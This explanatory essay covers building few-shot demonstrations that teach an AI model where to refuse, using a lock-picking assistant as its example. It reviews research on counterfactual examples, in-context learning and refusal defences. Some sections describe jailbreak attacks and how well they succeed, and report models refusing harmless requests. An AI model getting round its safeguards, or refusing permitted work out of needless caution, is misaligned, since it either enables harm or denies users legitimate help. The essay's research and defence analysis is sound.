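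They also measured contrast consistency, which is how often a model got every example in a contrast set right, including the original. On a dataset where the task is to judge whether a sentence correctly describes two photographs, the model was right on 76.4% of the original examples and 61.1% of the edited ones, but on only 30.1% of complete sets. Consistency is useful for evaluating refusals too, because a model that treats both requests in a matched pair alike gets half the requests right but none of the pairs. A high score still doesn't prove that a model has learned the boundary, because nobody can write every possible edit.

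Edited examples have a weaker record as training data. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) studied a dataset that other researchers had built by paying people to make minimal edits that changed the label. It contained 1,700 original examples and 6,600 edited versions. A model trained on all 8,300 handled new kinds of text better than one trained on only the originals, but no better than one trained on 8,300 ordinary examples. It did worse than both when the test sentences ended with the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true". Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits had strengthened a link between negative words and contradiction. The edited set was also less varied, with about 70% as many distinct short phrases as the ordinary set of the same size.

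Joshi and He (2021) offer an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Suppose a picture caption describes two children eating pizza, and an editor makes a statement about it false by changing "eating" to "drinking". The pair teaches a model to rely on the verb. The rest of the statement, including the number of children, seems irrelevant because it stays the same while the label changes. The model may then miss a false statement about three children eating, which it might have caught without the edited data.

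Joshi and He analyze this for a simple linear learner. The learner ignores misleading features if the edits change all the relevant ones, but if the edits change only some, it cannot distinguish the other relevant features from misleading ones. When the misleading features are as strong as the relevant ones, partial editing is worse than no editing if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the relevant signal (as a share of the squared class mean). A real model showed the same pattern. After training on pairs that differed by inserted words, it scored 79.3% on new insertions, against 74.9% for a model trained on ordinary data, but on edits that added or removed a negation, it scored 55.0% against 69.3%. With the size of the training set held constant, more types of edit gave better results on unfamiliar text.

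Other results also favour variety. In *CORE*, Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) used retrieved, naturally occurring text to guide a language model's edits. This improved performance on unfamiliar data more than other ways of adding examples did. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) found that looser rewrites worked better than minimal edits for training sentiment classifiers, although the rewrites still had to stay fairly close to the originals.

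All of these experiments used small models fine-tuned to classify text, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to refusals. But the reasoning behind Joshi and He's result applies to the lock assistant. If every answered twin changes "my neighbour's" to "my own" and none removes the request for instructions, the set teaches the model that only ownership matters. The model could then refuse to explain how burglars choose houses.

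### Writing pairs for the lock assistant

Gardner and colleagues recommend that the people who know the task best write the edits, after listing what they want to cover. They advise against watching a model's outputs while editing, because the examples will drift towards that model's quirks, but they see no problem with trying a few edits on a model beforehand to decide which are worth the time. For most of the ten datasets, an edit took one to three minutes, so a hundred would take at most five hours. They developed this routine for test sets, and their results do not show that models learn better from pairs written this way, but it is still a sensible basis for writing demonstrations.

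Building a pair starts with writing the rule as conditions that an editor can change one at a time. The lock assistant should refuse if a request asks how to get into a property and the person getting in has no permission. A rule like "refuse requests that facilitate burglary" wouldn't help, because an editor couldn't tell from it what to remove to make a request acceptable.

The editor then lists the cues that accompany harm. Alarming words are the obvious one, but the five requests refused in the original set also share a style. Each is a single short question with no background, and four begin with "How". If the answered requests were polite paragraphs about a lost key, the model could learn to tell the two groups apart by style.

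With both lists ready, the editor takes a harmful request and changes it until only the harmful element is gone. The lock rule has two conditions, so this gives two answered twins, one with permission and one that doesn't ask for instructions. The editor then goes back to the harmful request and removes only the cues, which gives another refusal. Repeating the harmless edits on that version completes a set of six:

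| | With "break into" | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (refuse) | "How do I break into my neighbour's house while she is away?" | "How do I get into my neighbour's house while she is away, without her knowing?" |
| With permission (answer) | "How do I break into my house while my neighbour is away with the key?" | "How do I get into my neighbour's house while she is away? She asked me to feed her cat." |
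| No instructions wanted (answer) | "Could anyone break into my neighbour's house while she is away?" | "Could anyone get into my neighbour's house while she is away, without her knowing?" |

The label changes from row to row but stays the same within each row. The set has the same structure as the six-request set that worked for several kinds of learner in the eight-rule example.

Removing a surface cue can also remove the fact that makes a request harmful. Replacing "break into" with "get into" produces "How do I get into my neighbour's house while she is away?", which could come from someone who has promised to water the plants. "Break into" was the only clear sign that the user had no permission, so the editor has to restore that fact in plain words, here with "without her knowing". Those words could become a new cue, so one of the answered requests repeats them. Other refused requests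 should express the lack of permission differently, for example by mentioning that an ex-partner has changed the locks.

One set of six does not cover the rule. The next set could start from the office and the laptop, with a locked-out employee in place of the homeowner, and another could involve a locksmith. Joshi and He's results suggest that new types of edit will help more than repeating the "my own house" edit.

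### Checking the pairs

By this standard, the question about the shed is a poor partner for the break-in request. "How do I break into my own shed after losing the key?" changes the building and the circumstances as well as the ownership, so the pair is also consistent with the rule that sheds are fine, or that a lost key excuses anything. Editors overlook these extra changes because they know which change they meant to make. A colleague who sees the two requests without their labels and lists every difference is more likely to catch them. Where grammar or common sense forces a second change, as with the key in the homeowner's request in the table, the editor can vary that change from pair to pair.

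Some twins that are meant to be harmless are still harmful. If a character in a novel asks the original question, the request no longer states a harmful intent, but a detailed answer would contain the same instructions. Reviewers should therefore apply the written rule to each twin on its own and consider what a full answer would contain. This check can also expose a problem with the rule. For example, a burglar can claim to own a house, and instructions for opening your own lock also work on other people's. Policy writers can accept that risk for locks because the instructions help people who are locked out, but they can't accept it for nerve agents, so the rule there has to depend on what the answer would reveal, whatever the user says about permission. To write a harmless twin under that rule, an editor would replace a request for a synthesis route with one about the treaty that bans the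 weapon, and leave the user's stated purpose unchanged.

Even when every label is right, the two requests in a pair may be easy to tell apart by length or style. Huang and colleagues cite studies of the sentence-pair task in which models were given only the second sentence and still scored up to 35 points above chance. Developers can run a similar test on their demonstrations by deleting the words that bear on permission and on whether the user wants instructions, then asking a colleague or a simple classifier to guess the labels from what remains. If the guesses are more accurate than always choosing the more common label, the remaining text contains clues to the label. With only a few pairs, counting words and comparing opening phrases may be enough.

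Length is the most likely unintended cue, because an innocent explanation makes a request longer. The longest request in the table is the one about feeding the cat, and a model trained on a hundred like it could learn to answer anyone who gives a reason. Some of the requests to be refused should therefore include a reason that does not amount to permission, such as "How do I get into my neighbour's house while she is away? She owes me money." The order of the examples can also be a cue. *What Direct Instruction is*, a forum post about teaching people, warns that if positive and negative examples alternate, a learner may decide that every second object belongs to the concept.

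Reviewers will sometimes disagree about a label, even on well-made examples. When Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on one another's edits, they scored 93.9% on film reviews and 73% on a harder reading test. At least two people should label each request independently, without knowing which reply the editor intended. If they disagree because the wording is vague, the editor can clarify the request. For example, a user who asks "How do I get into my flat?" could also mention being the tenant.

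Other disagreements come from gaps in the rule. When a landlord asks how to get into a rented flat, for example, it may be unclear whether the owner's or the occupier's permission counts. A majority vote would settle the label but leave the rule unclear, and the next editor might label a similar case the other way. Whoever is responsible for the policy should decide, and the request should stay out of the demonstrations until they do. If they decide that the occupier's permission counts, the demonstrations should refuse the landlord's request and answer the same question about a flat that is empty between tenants.

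## What language models infer from examples in a prompt

The effect of even a carefully built set of pairs depends on what the model learned before. Its training text already included many refusals and conversations about locks, so a few examples may do little more than indicate which familiar pattern applies.

### Examples as evidence for a familiar task

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a mathematical theory. They start from the fact that a document usually follows one underlying pattern, which they call a concept. In short biographies, for example, a name tends to lead to a nationality and then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. If a prompt gives the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi and then names Marie Curie, the model can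 infer the concept in the same way and continue with "Polish".

In this account, the model's prediction is an average over all the concepts it knows:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt).

The second factor is the weight of each concept, which grows for concepts that fit the examples. Xie and colleagues proved that the weight ends up on the right concept if each example reveals more about that concept than the prompt's odd format obscures. The format is odd because few real documents consist of unrelated examples in a row. They also proved that longer examples reduce errors, because the inputs are evidence as well as the labels. The proofs cover only text from a simple statistical generator, but small networks trained on such text behaved as predicted. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends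 the account to large models in practical use.

For the lock assistant, the account can be written as odds between the boundary and the rule "refuse if there is an alarming word". Each example multiplies the odds by

p(label | boundary) / p(label | cue rule).

With the 10% error rate from the earlier calculation, answering the shed owner multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or nine. The five original refusals fit both rules, so each multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9, or one.

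If the odds were even beforehand, that one near miss makes the boundary rule 90% likely. The model would then answer the next request of this kind with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. A second near miss raises this to 89%, just below the 90% maximum set by the assumed error rate.

The theory assumes that the model learned the intended concept in training. If it didn't, more examples only add weight to whichever learned concept fits them best.

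### Which of two fitting rules a model uses

Language models usually favor some explanations of a prompt's examples over others before they see the first example. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) measured this preference. Each of their prompts contained 16 texts, half labeled 1 and half labeled 0, and two features predicted the label equally well. For example, in one prompt the positive reviews all ended in one punctuation mark and the negative reviews in another. The model then labeled 1,200 new texts in which the two features predicted different labels, so each answer showed which feature it had used. Si and colleagues repeated this with three random sets of examples for each pair of features. They tested two versions of GPT-3: davinci, a plain text predictor, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI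 had also trained to follow instructions.

When sentiment competed with punctuation, Davinci followed sentiment on 98.3% of the test reviews and text-davinci-002 on 99.1%. Sentiment also determined the label at least 92% of the time when the competing feature was length, capital letters or the presence of particular words. So a language model does not automatically adopt the most superficial rule that fits the examples.

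But the preference depended on the task and the model. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, davinci mostly labeled by genre instead (88.5%), while text-davinci-002 usually labeled by the intended feature (65.9%). On toxic comments, the task closest to refusing harmful requests, neither version had a clear preference. Text-davinci-002 labeled by toxicity 45.9% of the time and otherwise by the rival feature, such as the religion or race mentioned in the comment.

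Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards the less favoured feature in four ways. They replaced half the examples with ones that fit only the intended feature, used descriptive labels such as "short" and "long" in place of 1 and 0, stated the rule as an instruction, or added a one-line explanation to each example. The table shows how often text-davinci-002 then followed the intended feature when sentiment was the rival:

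| Intended feature | No steering | Half the examples decisive | Descriptive labels | Instruction | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final punctuation | 0.9% | 2.0% | 3.4% | about 15% | 49.5% |
| Length | 1.4% | 23.9% | 72.3% | 18.9% | 57.4% |
| Capitalised words | 1.6% | 43.8% | 12.8% | 38.3% | 44.0% |
| Film or restaurant review | 7.6% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 73.6% |

The first row is hard to reconcile with the ninefold calculation. Eight decisive examples should have multiplied the odds in favour of punctuation by 9⁸, or about 43 million, yet the model's use of punctuation rose by only about one percentage point. Either the model began with an enormous preference for sentiment, or each label shifted the odds far less than the calculation assumes. Si and colleagues suggest that models partly recognise tasks they already know, rather than simply learning the rule from the examples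 in the prompt. A developer can use the odds to see which examples are informative, but not to predict how many will be enough.

The results on toxic comments are more troubling for safety work, because text-davinci-002 was easier to steer away from toxicity than towards it. The model followed the rival feature 86.5% of the time when explanations pointed to it, but followed toxicity only 60.6% of the time with explanations that pointed to toxicity and 57.5% with decisive examples. These percentages won't carry over to refusals, because both models are long obsolete and were labeling text 1 or 0, not refusing requests. But the design is easy to copy for refusals, with one feature being whether a request crosses the boundary into harm and the other being whether it contains an alarming word.

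### Shortcuts in newer models

Later work confirms that models pick up accidental patterns from a prompt. *Simulating Human-Like Learning Dynamics with LLM-Empowered Agents* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Tang and colleagues that called language models "lazy learners" because they rely on spurious correlations in the examples. Models trained to reason at length can do this too. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) describes a visual puzzle in which OpenAI's o3 had to notice that a grey shape served as a template. Instead, o3 came up with the rule of deleting the most frequent colour, which worked on every demonstration only because grey happened to be the most frequent colour in each.

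Less ambiguous examples help a model infer the intended rule. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) compares two pools of examples for the same task, one compatible with several rules and one that points more strongly to a single rule. With two, four or eight examples per prompt, models with 30 billion and 235 billion weights were more accurate when the examples came from the second pool. The gap generally widened as the number of examples grew, so increasing the number of ambiguous examples did not make up for their ambiguity. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) reports the same comparison and result.

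A few unambiguous examples can also stand out in a mostly ambiguous prompt. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) mixed two ambiguous examples with every unambiguous one and tracked attention, the mechanism that sets how much each part of a prompt influences the next prediction. After the positions of the examples were balanced, attention shifted towards the unambiguous ones. This is encouraging for a developer who inherits a long list of refusals and can add only a few near misses, although the tasks were simple mappings rather than decisions about harm.

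### How much the labels matter

All of this depends on the model using the labels, which an influential experiment called into question. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested 12 models on 26 datasets, using prompts with 16 examples each. Replacing the correct labels with random ones usually lowered performance by no more than five points, with an average drop of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Performance fell further when unrelated sentences replaced the example texts, by 3 to 16 points for several models. When the examples no longer paired texts with labels, those models did about as poorly as with no examples.

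Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly convey what kind of text to expect, which labels are possible and what format to use. The model then matches texts to labels using what it learned in training. If refusals worked the same way, the model would infer from the lock demonstrations that this assistant gets questions about burglary and sometimes declines them, but it would rely on its training to decide which ones to decline.

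Several replies showed that the averages hid large differences between tasks. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reports that on a hate-speech dataset, the model GPT-J scored about 80 points lower with entirely wrong labels than with correct ones. Across 17 datasets, each percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.3 points on average. Labels mattered least on tasks that the model could barely do. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) reports that predictions almost always depend on the labels and that models can learn truly novel tasks from a prompt, but that they have trouble fully overcoming preferences from their original training.

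Inverted labels are a harsher test of those preferences. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) describes prompts in which every label is the opposite of the truth, so a model that adopts the inverted rule scores below chance. The larger models scored below chance, but GPT-3 models fell only to chance, which means they had stopped applying the usual rule without adopting the new one. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training models to follow instructions made them worse at adopting inverted rules, and that further training on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability.

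Small models still have this problem. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), they matched the inverted labels on 51.6% and 52.6% of reviews in two sentiment datasets, which is about what guessing would achieve. (The paper also makes much of a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. That measure requires a prediction to match both the true label and its opposite, so it could not be anything else.)

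Examples can change stronger models' answers considerably. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested models on images that contradict common knowledge. When asked to count things in these images without any examples, the models often gave the correct answer a probability near zero. Sixteen examples raised that probability substantially and left answers about ordinary images mostly unchanged. Much of the effect of examples appears to arise at the labels. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) found that the model inferred the rule from relations across the examples, but the rule's direct contribution to the model's decision was concentrated at the labels.

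Min and colleagues were therefore right that examples often point to a task the model already knows, but readers who concluded that labels are unimportant were wrong. A mislabeled safety demonstration may do little harm where the model already strongly favors one answer, and a lot where it doesn't.

### What examples of helping teach about harmful requests

A developer who adds answered near misses to a prompt might worry that all this helpfulness will spread to harmful requests. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, provide evidence on this. Every example in their prompts showed the assistant helping, sometimes with a harmless request and sometimes with a harmful one. The final request was always harmful, and they measured how often the model complied. They compared three hypotheses:

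- Only the total number of examples matters, because the model learns that this assistant complies with everything.
- Only the harmful examples matter, because the model would help with harmless requests anyway.
- Both kinds matter, but differently. Harmless examples could amplify the effect of the harmful ones by encouraging cooperation, or dilute it by reinforcing the model's usual character.

They tested four open models on 1,404 harmful requests, each with two random draws of examples. With the total number of examples fixed, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B generally complied more as the share of harmful examples rose, which rules out the first hypothesis for these models. GPT-OSS-20B barely responded to the examples. It showed a statistically detectable difference in some conditions, but none when the harmless examples were rewrites of harmful ones.

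To separate the other two hypotheses, Dai and Patel fixed the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32, varied the number of harmless ones and fitted the model

log-odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ log(harmful examples + 1) + β₂ log(harmless examples + 1).

If β₂ is zero, only the harmful examples matter. A negative value means dilution and a positive one amplification. The last column below converts each coefficient into the effect of going from no harmless examples to 31, taking the logarithms as natural:

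| Model | β₂ | Odds of complying with a harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | multiplied by 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | multiplied by 0.54 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 (not significant) | multiplied by 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | multiplied by 1.12 |

The developer's worry is therefore mostly unfounded for these four models. Ordinary helpful exchanges that had little to do with safety made two of them less likely to comply with harmful requests. Llama's compliance rate on harmful requests was 33.8% with no examples and 10.5 percentage points lower after 48 harmless and 16 harmful examples.

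Training seems to determine whether harmless examples make a model more likely to comply. Dai and Patel repeated the test on published versions of OLMo from different stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample replies, β₂ was +0.092, enough for 31 harmless examples to raise the odds of compliance by about 38%. The effect disappeared after preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of replies with the better one marked (β₂ was −0.011, not significant), and did not return in the final version. These results come from one family of models, and Dai and Patel do not establish what changed inside it.

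Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about safety demonstrations. First, the harmless examples behind these coefficients came from general chats, not near misses. Dai and Patel repeated the first test with harmless requests that sounded risky and with harmless rewrites that kept the sentence structure of harmful requests, and compliance followed the same trends. But in that test, more harmful examples always meant fewer harmless ones, so it cannot isolate the effect of dilution. Second, they tested compliance only on harmful requests, so the results cannot distinguish a clearer boundary from a caution shift.

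### Recognising harm and refusing are separate

The dilution result fits the view that examples bring out a boundary the model already has. Studies of models' internal workings make this view more precise by finding separate signals for whether a request is harmful and whether to refuse it.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for these signals at the last word or word fragment of the user's request and, slightly later, at the end of the markers that close the user's turn. At each point they recorded the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, and checked which requests had similar states.

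The model's mistakes were the informative cases. At the end of the request, harmless requests that the model would refuse looked like other harmless requests, and harmful requests that it would answer looked like other harmful ones. A few markers later, the first group looked like other requests the model would refuse, and the second like others it would answer. A model that refuses a harmless request may thus have correctly registered that the request was harmless.

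Zhao and colleagues also altered the models' internal states. They computed a "harmfulness direction", the average difference between the states for harmful and harmless requests, and a corresponding direction for refusal. Adding either direction to the state for a harmless request made models refuse it. To distinguish the two directions, they asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. For a request about making a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

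One reader of the forum post *llms encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that saying "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. The authors accepted that their refusal direction may mostly trigger words of refusal, and that a deeper concept of declining might not exist in these models. The objection casts more doubt on the name "refusal" than on the finding that the two directions are separate, since only the harmfulness direction changed the models' judgment of harm.

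Later studies also find a separation between recognizing harm and refusing, though it differs between models. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds that in a multilingual model, the middle layers detect harm and the late layers make the change that produces a refusal, and that the two are almost unrelated. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) swapped parts of OLMo-3-7B's internal state between the two requests in each of 42 matched pairs. The model's refusals depended on a narrow signal of harm, while its moral judgments drew on much broader information. A less direct comparison suggested that Llama's refusals do use the broader information.

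If refusal in a given model depends on such a narrow signal, the model could represent who has permission to enter a house without that information affecting whether it refuses. The lock demonstrations would then have to make refusal depend on a distinction the model already represents.

Models may also have several ways of refusing before any safety training. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first few words of replies to XSTest from a version of OLMo-3-7B trained only to predict text. When replies began with an apology, the model refused safe and unsafe prompts alike, even a question about stopping a Python process. When they began with a paragraph break and "Okay", which often opens worked reasoning in the training data, it refused more selectively, much as the finished versions of OLMo do. Neither opening contained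 information about which requests to refuse. A prompt full of curt apologies might likewise lead a model to refuse everything, even if it can tell safe requests from unsafe ones.

These experiments changed internal states or opening words, not demonstrations, so we can only infer what they mean for safety demonstrations. They suggest two possible explanations for over-refusal. Demonstrations may have changed which requests the model classifies as harmful, or they may have made refusal more likely regardless of that classification. Asking the model separately whether the shed owner's request could cause harm gives a rough indication of which has happened. If it answers no but still refuses the request, the second explanation is more likely, which is consistent with a caution shift.

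### Policies that depart from the model's default

When a policy matches what the model does by default, almost any sensible set of demonstrations will appear to work. But suppose the two differ: the lock assistant's policy is to help only with the occupier's permission, so it should refuse a landlord who wants to enter a rented flat unannounced, while the model's default is to help owners. Demonstrations of refusing burglars and helping cat-sitters fit both rules, so they give the model no evidence about which one to follow. Only the landlord cases provide that evidence, and the punctuation experiment suggests that it could take many of them to overcome a strong default.

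Most of the examples should therefore come from requests that the model handles differently from the policy when it has no demonstrations. It also makes sense to state the rule in words. Si and colleagues found that instructions raised text-davinci-002's use of the less favoured feature by 24 points on average, slightly more than decisive examples did. Instructions had no effect on davinci, which was not trained to follow them, but almost every product today runs on a model that was.

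To teach a policy stricter than the model's default, the examples have to show refusals of requests that the model represents as harmless. For instance, a property manager may want the assistant to refuse lock-opening instructions even to owners. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies across categories of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent. If the examples act mainly through this shared refusal direction, they could also make the model refuse requests on other topics. Including answered requests from neighbouring topics, such as choosing a lock for a garden gate, would give the model evidence that the policy is narrower.

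A policy may also depend on a distinction that the model doesn't make. Xie and colleagues' theory doesn't cover that case, because it assumes that the model already has the intended concept. Kossen and colleagues show that a model can learn something new from a prompt, but Min and colleagues suggest that tasks requiring this may need fine-tuning on labeled data.

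## Experiments with refusals alone and with refusals mixed with answers

Several research teams have put refusals into prompts and measured what models refused afterwards. Most wanted to protect against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, so they took their examples from requests that almost anyone would refuse. Their results show fairly clearly what refusals do on their own and what changes when a developer adds ordinary answers, but they show much less about the boundary between harmful and harmless requests.

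### One or two refusals before the request

*Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposed the simplest method, In-Context Defense. The developer puts one or two harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, before the user's message, which may be about something unrelated. In the paper's example, someone asks for a tutorial on making a bomb, and the assistant declines because bombs are illegal and dangerous.

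Wei and colleagues drew their example requests at random from AdvBench, a list of about 500 harmful requests, and then attacked four models with disguised AdvBench requests. One attack adds a string of characters developed on other models. Against Vicuna, an open chat model, it succeeded 60% of the time with no defence, 12% with one example refusal in the prompt and 4% with two. In another attack, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request to find a version that the target model will answer. Two refusals cut that attack's success from 26% to 2% on Llama 2 and from 20% to 2% on GPT-4, but only from 59% to 48% on Vicuna. The defence was weaker when the attacker could tailor the added characters to a prompt containing the refusals. Success then averaged 40% over three models, down from 65%.

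Wei and colleagues also call the method harmless, unlike filters that reject innocent prompts. Their evidence comes from GLUE, a set of language tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, and MT-Bench, which grades how helpfully a model follows general instructions. With two refusals in the prompt, Vicuna's GLUE score went from 70.3 to 69.8 and GPT-4's from 88.1 to 89.4. But neither test is designed to include harmless requests that sound harmful, so a model that refused every request containing "break into" would get about the same scores. They also ran these tests only on Vicuna and GPT-4, leaving out Llama 2, the most restrictive model in XSTest's first results. Some later work has been more careful. For instance, *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) checks its defence for over-refusal on XSTest.

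### A theory of two modes

To explain why a refusal about bombs should affect requests about anything else, Wei and colleagues treat a model as a mixture of two modes:

P = λP_H + (1 − λ)P_S.

P_H is a mode that produces harmful replies, P_S is a mode that produces safe ones, and λ is the weight of the harmful mode before the model has seen any examples. The theory rests on three assumptions:

- Both modes give any request the same probability, so only the replies are evidence about which mode is active.
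- Within one mode, earlier conversation does not affect the reply to the current request.
- Each refusal in the examples is more probable in the safe mode than in the harmful one, by a factor of more than e^Δ.

Each refusal then divides the odds of the harmful mode by at least e^Δ. Wei and colleagues score the harmfulness of a reply from 0 to 1. They prove that, for a new harmful request, the model's expected score is at most ε above the safe mode's if the number of refusals, k, satisfies

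k ≥ (1/Δ) × [ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − λ)) + ln(1/ε)].

Suppose the harmful mode starts with a weight of 10% and each refusal is nine times as probable in the safe mode as in the harmful mode. Two refusals change the odds of the harmful mode from 1:9 to 1:729. By the formula, it takes three refusals to guarantee a score within 0.01 of the safe mode's.

The theorem covers only harmful requests, because Wei and colleagues draw the examples and the new request from the same pool of harmful requests. It also measures only harm, so it doesn't penalize refusing the shed owner. A "safe" mode that refused every request, even the one about the garden gate, would satisfy all three assumptions.

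The second assumption also prevents the examples from moving the boundary, because they can change how much weight each mode gets but not what either mode does with a particular request. If the safe mode already helps the shed owner and refuses the burglar, refusal examples make the model more likely to do the same. If the safe mode refuses both, refusal examples produce a caution shift.

Extending the theory to harmless requests has an awkward consequence for near misses. If the harmful mode is more likely to help the shed owner, an example of helping him is evidence for that mode, so the theory predicts that the model will become more willing to help burglars too.

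Other defences seem to work by shifting the model's general caution. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (2025) compares refusal probabilities for harmful and harmless requests. Safety reminders in the system prompt raised both probabilities without necessarily widening the gap between them, whereas defences that rewrote the user's request did widen it.

### Refusals tested near the boundary

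Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, supplied the test that the original paper lacked. They ran In-Context Defense and ten other defences on six small open models, using XSTest's prompts without any jailbreak. GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. For five of the models, adding the refusals had these effects:

| Model | Safe prompts fully refused | Unsafe prompts accepted |
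|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6.8% → 11.7% | 18.1% → 13.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.4% → 7.2% | 11.1% → 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.4% → 2.4% | 28.0% → 35.0% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0.8% → 3.6% | 31.5% → 26.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 8.0% → 6.4% | 15.0% → 15.6% |

The sixth model, Llama 3.1 8B, accepted 6.5% of unsafe prompts, down from 7.5%. DeepSeek and Phi refused more of both the safe and unsafe prompts, which is consistent with a shift toward caution. Gemma and Mistral got worse on both measures, and none of the other five models improved on both.

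Most of these changes could be due to chance, but checking that requires the correct prompt counts. The paper's text gives 250 unsafe and 200 safe prompts, which reverses the counts in the set Röttger and colleagues wrote. The percentages confirm the mistake, since Mistral's 0.4% on safe prompts is one prompt out of 250 but would be less than one out of 200.

None of the differences in the table is statistically significant at the 5% level when calculated from the correct counts, treating the runs with and without refusals as separate samples. The closest to significance are the extra refusals of safe prompts by DeepSeek (12 more prompts) and Phi (seven more). Mistral's rise from 28% to 35% on unsafe prompts is a difference of 14 prompts out of 200, which chance could explain.

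The only change far outside that range is in Phi's partial refusal rate on safe prompts, which rose from 8.4% to 22.4%. This rate probably includes full refusals, because Phi's full and partial rates for another defence add up to 111%. If so, the number of safe prompts that Phi refused at least in part rose from 21 to 56.

Zhang and colleagues used the same prompts in both runs, so a paired test would be more sensitive. DeepSeek's net rise of 12 refusals would be statistically significant if at most 37 prompts changed outcome, counting changes in both directions. Readers can't tell from the published totals how many did, so the rise may be real.

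Demonstrations of refusals can cause a model to refuse harmless questions, or fail to prevent it from doing so. For example, when asked why black beans should never be president, a model with In-Context Defense declined to provide information on "harmful behavior such as racial discrimination". With a different defence, the reply was that black beans do not meet the requirements for office.

Zhang and colleagues also tried ordinary questions from the Open Assistant dataset, where any rise in refusals points to a caution shift. Full refusals rose slightly on all five models (Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen), from an average of 2.2% to 3.6%.

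The paper rightly concludes that In-Context Defense balances safety and usability better than the most conservative defences, but this is partly because it changed so little. Self-Defend, which has the model examine a request before answering, cut Mistral's acceptance of unsafe prompts to 1% but also made it fully refuse 80.8% of the safe ones. These results do not contradict the success of In-Context Defense against jailbreaks, since an example refusal may help a model resist a disguised request for a bomb without helping it judge a plain question near the boundary between safe and unsafe.

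### Adding ordinary answers

The refusals in these experiments had no answers beside them. Varshney, Dolin and colleagues (2024), in *The Art of Defending*, put both into the prompt. A typical set had two refusals, such as one of a request to steal someone's watch, and two ordinary answers, such as tips for staying healthy and the surface area of a cube. They tested three models with seven billion weights on 5,300 unsafe and 5,478 safe prompts, with and without an instruction to answer only if it was safe to do so. Each cell gives the share of unsafe prompts that got a harmful reply, followed by the share of safe prompts that the model declined:

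| Added to the prompt | Llama 2 | Orca 2 | Vicuna 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.0% / 0.4% | 45.2% / 1.2% | 38.9% / 8.5% |
| Instruction | 7.9% / 2.3% | 15.4% / 1.8% | 15.7% / 1.3% |
| Examples | 3.5% / 1.5% | 8.4% / 1.5% | 13.9% / 2.3% |
| Examples and instruction | 2.9% / 2.2% | 5.3% / 2.2% | 9.3% / 2.1% |

The examples worked better than the instruction against harmful replies on all three models, and the two together worked best. But every set of examples in the table contains both refusals and answers, so the table cannot show what the answers contributed.

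A further test on Llama 2 isolates the effect of the ordinary answers. With two example refusals and no answers, the model gave harmful replies to 0.3% of the unsafe prompts but declined 43.4% of the safe ones. Adding two ordinary answers cut needless refusals to 1.5% and raised harmful replies to 3.5%. The larger number of examples does not explain the drop in needless refusals, because the model still declined about 40% of the safe prompts when given three or five example refusals and no answers. Over the whole test, the two ordinary answers prevented about 2,300 needless refusals and led to about 170 more harmful replies.

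This result also undermines the claim that In-Context Defense is harmless. Llama 2, which Wei and colleagues left out of their harmlessness tests, refused more than 40% of everyday requests after seeing two example refusals. The two studies worded and presented their examples differently, so Wei and colleagues' prompt might not produce the same rate.

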